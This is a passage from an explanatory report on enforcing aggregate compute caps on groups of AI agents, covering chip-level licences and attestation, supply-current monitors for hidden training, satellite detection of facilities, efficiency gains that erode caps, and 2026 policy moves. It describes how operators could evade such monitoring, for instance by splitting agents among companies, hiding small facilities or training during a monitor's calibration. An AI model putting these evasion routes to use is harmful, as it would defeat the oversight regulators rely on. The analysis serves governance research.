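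If an aggregate cap counts registered companies, an operator can evade it by dividing its agents among several of them. Suppose an operator runs 300,000 connected agents at 10¹³ FLOP/s each, for a total of 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, three times Aguirre's reporting threshold. Divided among four companies, each part uses 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and stays below the threshold. The enforcer would have to find out who ultimately owns the companies, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers such checks feasible in the near term for firms that rent out computers. Coordination is harder, because a customer can split its work among several providers or countries.

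### What chips can measure

Aguirre would build much of the enforcement into AI chips, using five kinds of tools:

- With *allow-listed connections*, a chip can link up only with chips on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
- A *metered licence* permits a certain amount of computation and then has to be renewed. A licence for 10²¹ FLOP would last a cluster running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s about 28 hours.
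- A *location check* measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away.
- An *attested report* is a statement about the chip's work, such as the amount of compute used to train a model, with a cryptographic signature that others can verify.
- A *speed limit* keeps a model from running faster than the regulator allows.

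Aguirre argues that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version, and that phones and laptops have used similar security features for years. Ansari, who rated the technical readiness of 20 mechanisms, is less optimistic about the tools that an international agreement would need most.

| Tool | What existed in April 2026 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' usage records | in use for billing and fraud detection | a view across providers and of companies' own computers |
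| Location checks | workable designs for software on existing chips | strong protection against tampering |
| Metered licences | circuit designs, and counters on Nvidia's H100 chip | working prototypes that resist tampering |
| Attested reports | a commercial version for single chips | support for large clusters |
| Chip-level connection limits | proposals | chips that enforce them |

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a faster option for location checks, in which a security processor is placed next to the chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It estimates that these devices would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips.

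Even a complete set of tools would measure the wrong thing for some groups, because a chip can count its operations but has no record of which agents read one another's messages. Limits on connection speed wouldn't keep agents from communicating. One proposal would limit a chip's connections outside an approved cluster to one gigabyte a second, which is hundreds of times the rate OpenAI's mathematical agents would have needed to send one another everything they wrote.

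Attested reports can be incomplete too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which an operator declares whether each job is training or inference, and the hardware produces a certificate for it. The certificates show only what the declared jobs did, so inspectors need separate evidence that the operator hasn't left out any large jobs.

A sensor outside the chip can provide such evidence. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's electric current while it was idle, training or running finished models. A monitor that had learned the pattern of permitted work then flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows with forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. But it can miss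 hidden training if the operator was already training during the recording it learned from.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The more important limitation for groups of agents is that the test treated inference as permitted work, so agents that only run inference would not set off an alarm for hidden training.

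### Chips that nobody has declared

An enforcer can monitor only the chips it knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into controlling the chips in monitored facilities, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits get lower, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings.

Satellites can reliably find a data centre with about 10,000 or more H100 chips, because it needs large cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. A facility with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The proposed limits compare as follows, using Aguirre's conversion into H100s.

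| Limit | Approximate number of H100s | Finding an undeclared facility of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's cap on speed | 100,000 | difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| Aguirre's reporting threshold | 1,000 | hard to tell from other commercial buildings |
| MIRI's threshold for declaring clusters | 16 | no distinctive outside sign |
| A cap low enough to affect 1,200 agents | 10 | no distinctive outside sign |

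So the caps that outsiders could check most easily are far too high to restrain the groups seen in 2026. Enforcing a low enough cap would depend mainly on records of who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think that much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, still roughly ten times as many as a cluster at Aguirre's cap would need.

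The satellite limit comes from a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics chips, which can run smaller models.

### How long a fixed cap holds

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g every year, a fixed cap admits ten times as much effective compute after

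ln 10 / ln g years.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until the cap admits ten times as much | Effect after five years |
|---|---|---|
| twofold | 3.3 years | 32 times |
| threefold | 2.1 years | 243 times |
| sixfold | 1.3 years | 7,800 times |

Genewein and colleagues assume the threefold annual rate for better algorithms, based on recent trends that may not continue. The other two rates are assumptions that show how much the result depends on the estimate. If tamper-resistant chips take five and a half years to become common, the short end of the estimate Ansari cites, a cap fixed at the start would by then allow about 420 times as much as it first did, at the threefold rate.

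These rates concern training. The compute needed to run an agent with a given ability may fall faster or more slowly, and it determines how many agents fit under a cap on speed. If it also fell threefold a year, a cap that allows ten million agents today would allow a hundred million after 2.1 years. An agency could lower the cap to compensate, as Aguirre's plan allows, but it would then have to find smaller facilities. A limit equal to 100,000 H100s would have to fall to 10,000 in 2.1 years and to 1,000 in 4.2, at which point satellites would be of little use. Faster chips add to the problem because they fit the same compute into a smaller building. Aguirre concedes that a fixed limit might eventually apply to individual chips, and that better algorithms could make compute largely irrelevant as a measure.

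Governments could try to slow this erosion by restricting research into more efficient methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that scans all requests to AI systems and all their outputs for signs of forbidden research. Companies already scan for other prohibited uses, so adding one more would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the scan covers everything would be much harder, and the scanning would obviously reduce users' privacy.

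Open-weight models also make a cap harder to enforce. Once a developer has published a model's weights (its parameters), anyone with suitable hardware can run copies, and nobody can recall them. Restricting the developer would no longer limit how those copies are used, so a cap on use would have to work through the hardware.

That hardware may also have many owners. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to ten billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. No single owner in such a network needs enough chips to attract attention. Regulators would have to combine records from different companies and countries to see the network's total computing power.

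### Who would agree to a cap

The best argument that caps are feasible is that a few companies control the supply of chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Governments could track each new chip from the factory to the data centre, and in the worst case they could halt production. Aguirre adds that verification would need only a handful of large companies to cooperate, and that chips could report how much they compute without revealing data or models. The largest groups of agents also need expensive computers, which few operators have.

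This argument is convincing for new chips and very large clusters, but weaker for the small groups that low caps would target. It also assumes that governments trust the measurements. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments that don't could give one another full access to all the work on their AI chips, or disconnect the chips and let rival inspectors confirm that they are off. Full access would expose commercial and military secrets, and disconnection would remove the danger but also the income from existing models.

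Rivalry between countries is another obstacle to metered licences, because whoever issues them can switch off other countries' chips. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote shut-off and calls it political, not technical. A group of governments could share the power, but nobody has worked out how in detail. Advocates also disagree about what the limits should be. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set a hard limit on training compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Only two set a hard limit on speed.

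US lawmakers in late 2026 were mainly concerned with where chips go. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes three bills that would crack down on chip smuggling, give Congress more oversight of exports and make allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. In November the Trump administration had discussed the bills with lawmakers but not endorsed them. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to put all three into the annual defence bill, which still had to pass.

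One of the three, the Chip Security Act, might provide part of what enforcing a cap would require. Supporters quoted in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* say it requires location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the version a House committee approved in March doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and accepts existing security practices. On either account, the bill would help establish where a chip is but wouldn't limit how many agents run on it.

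Company leaders had meanwhile begun calling for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment. Later that month, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Neither the accord nor the commitments to outside evaluators limit compute.

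No binding aggregate cap appears to have been in force anywhere by the end of 2026. The EU's threshold adds duties for developers but forbids nothing, and Ansari found in April that international proposals were still concepts or in early negotiations. He also found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on companies' self-reported compute figures.

Cloud providers could introduce a narrow form of aggregate cap without new chips or a treaty. They already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and they can suspend accounts. A provider could therefore cap the total computing power one customer uses, however many agents the customer registers. Such a cap wouldn't cover companies that own their data centres, including some of the largest AI developers.
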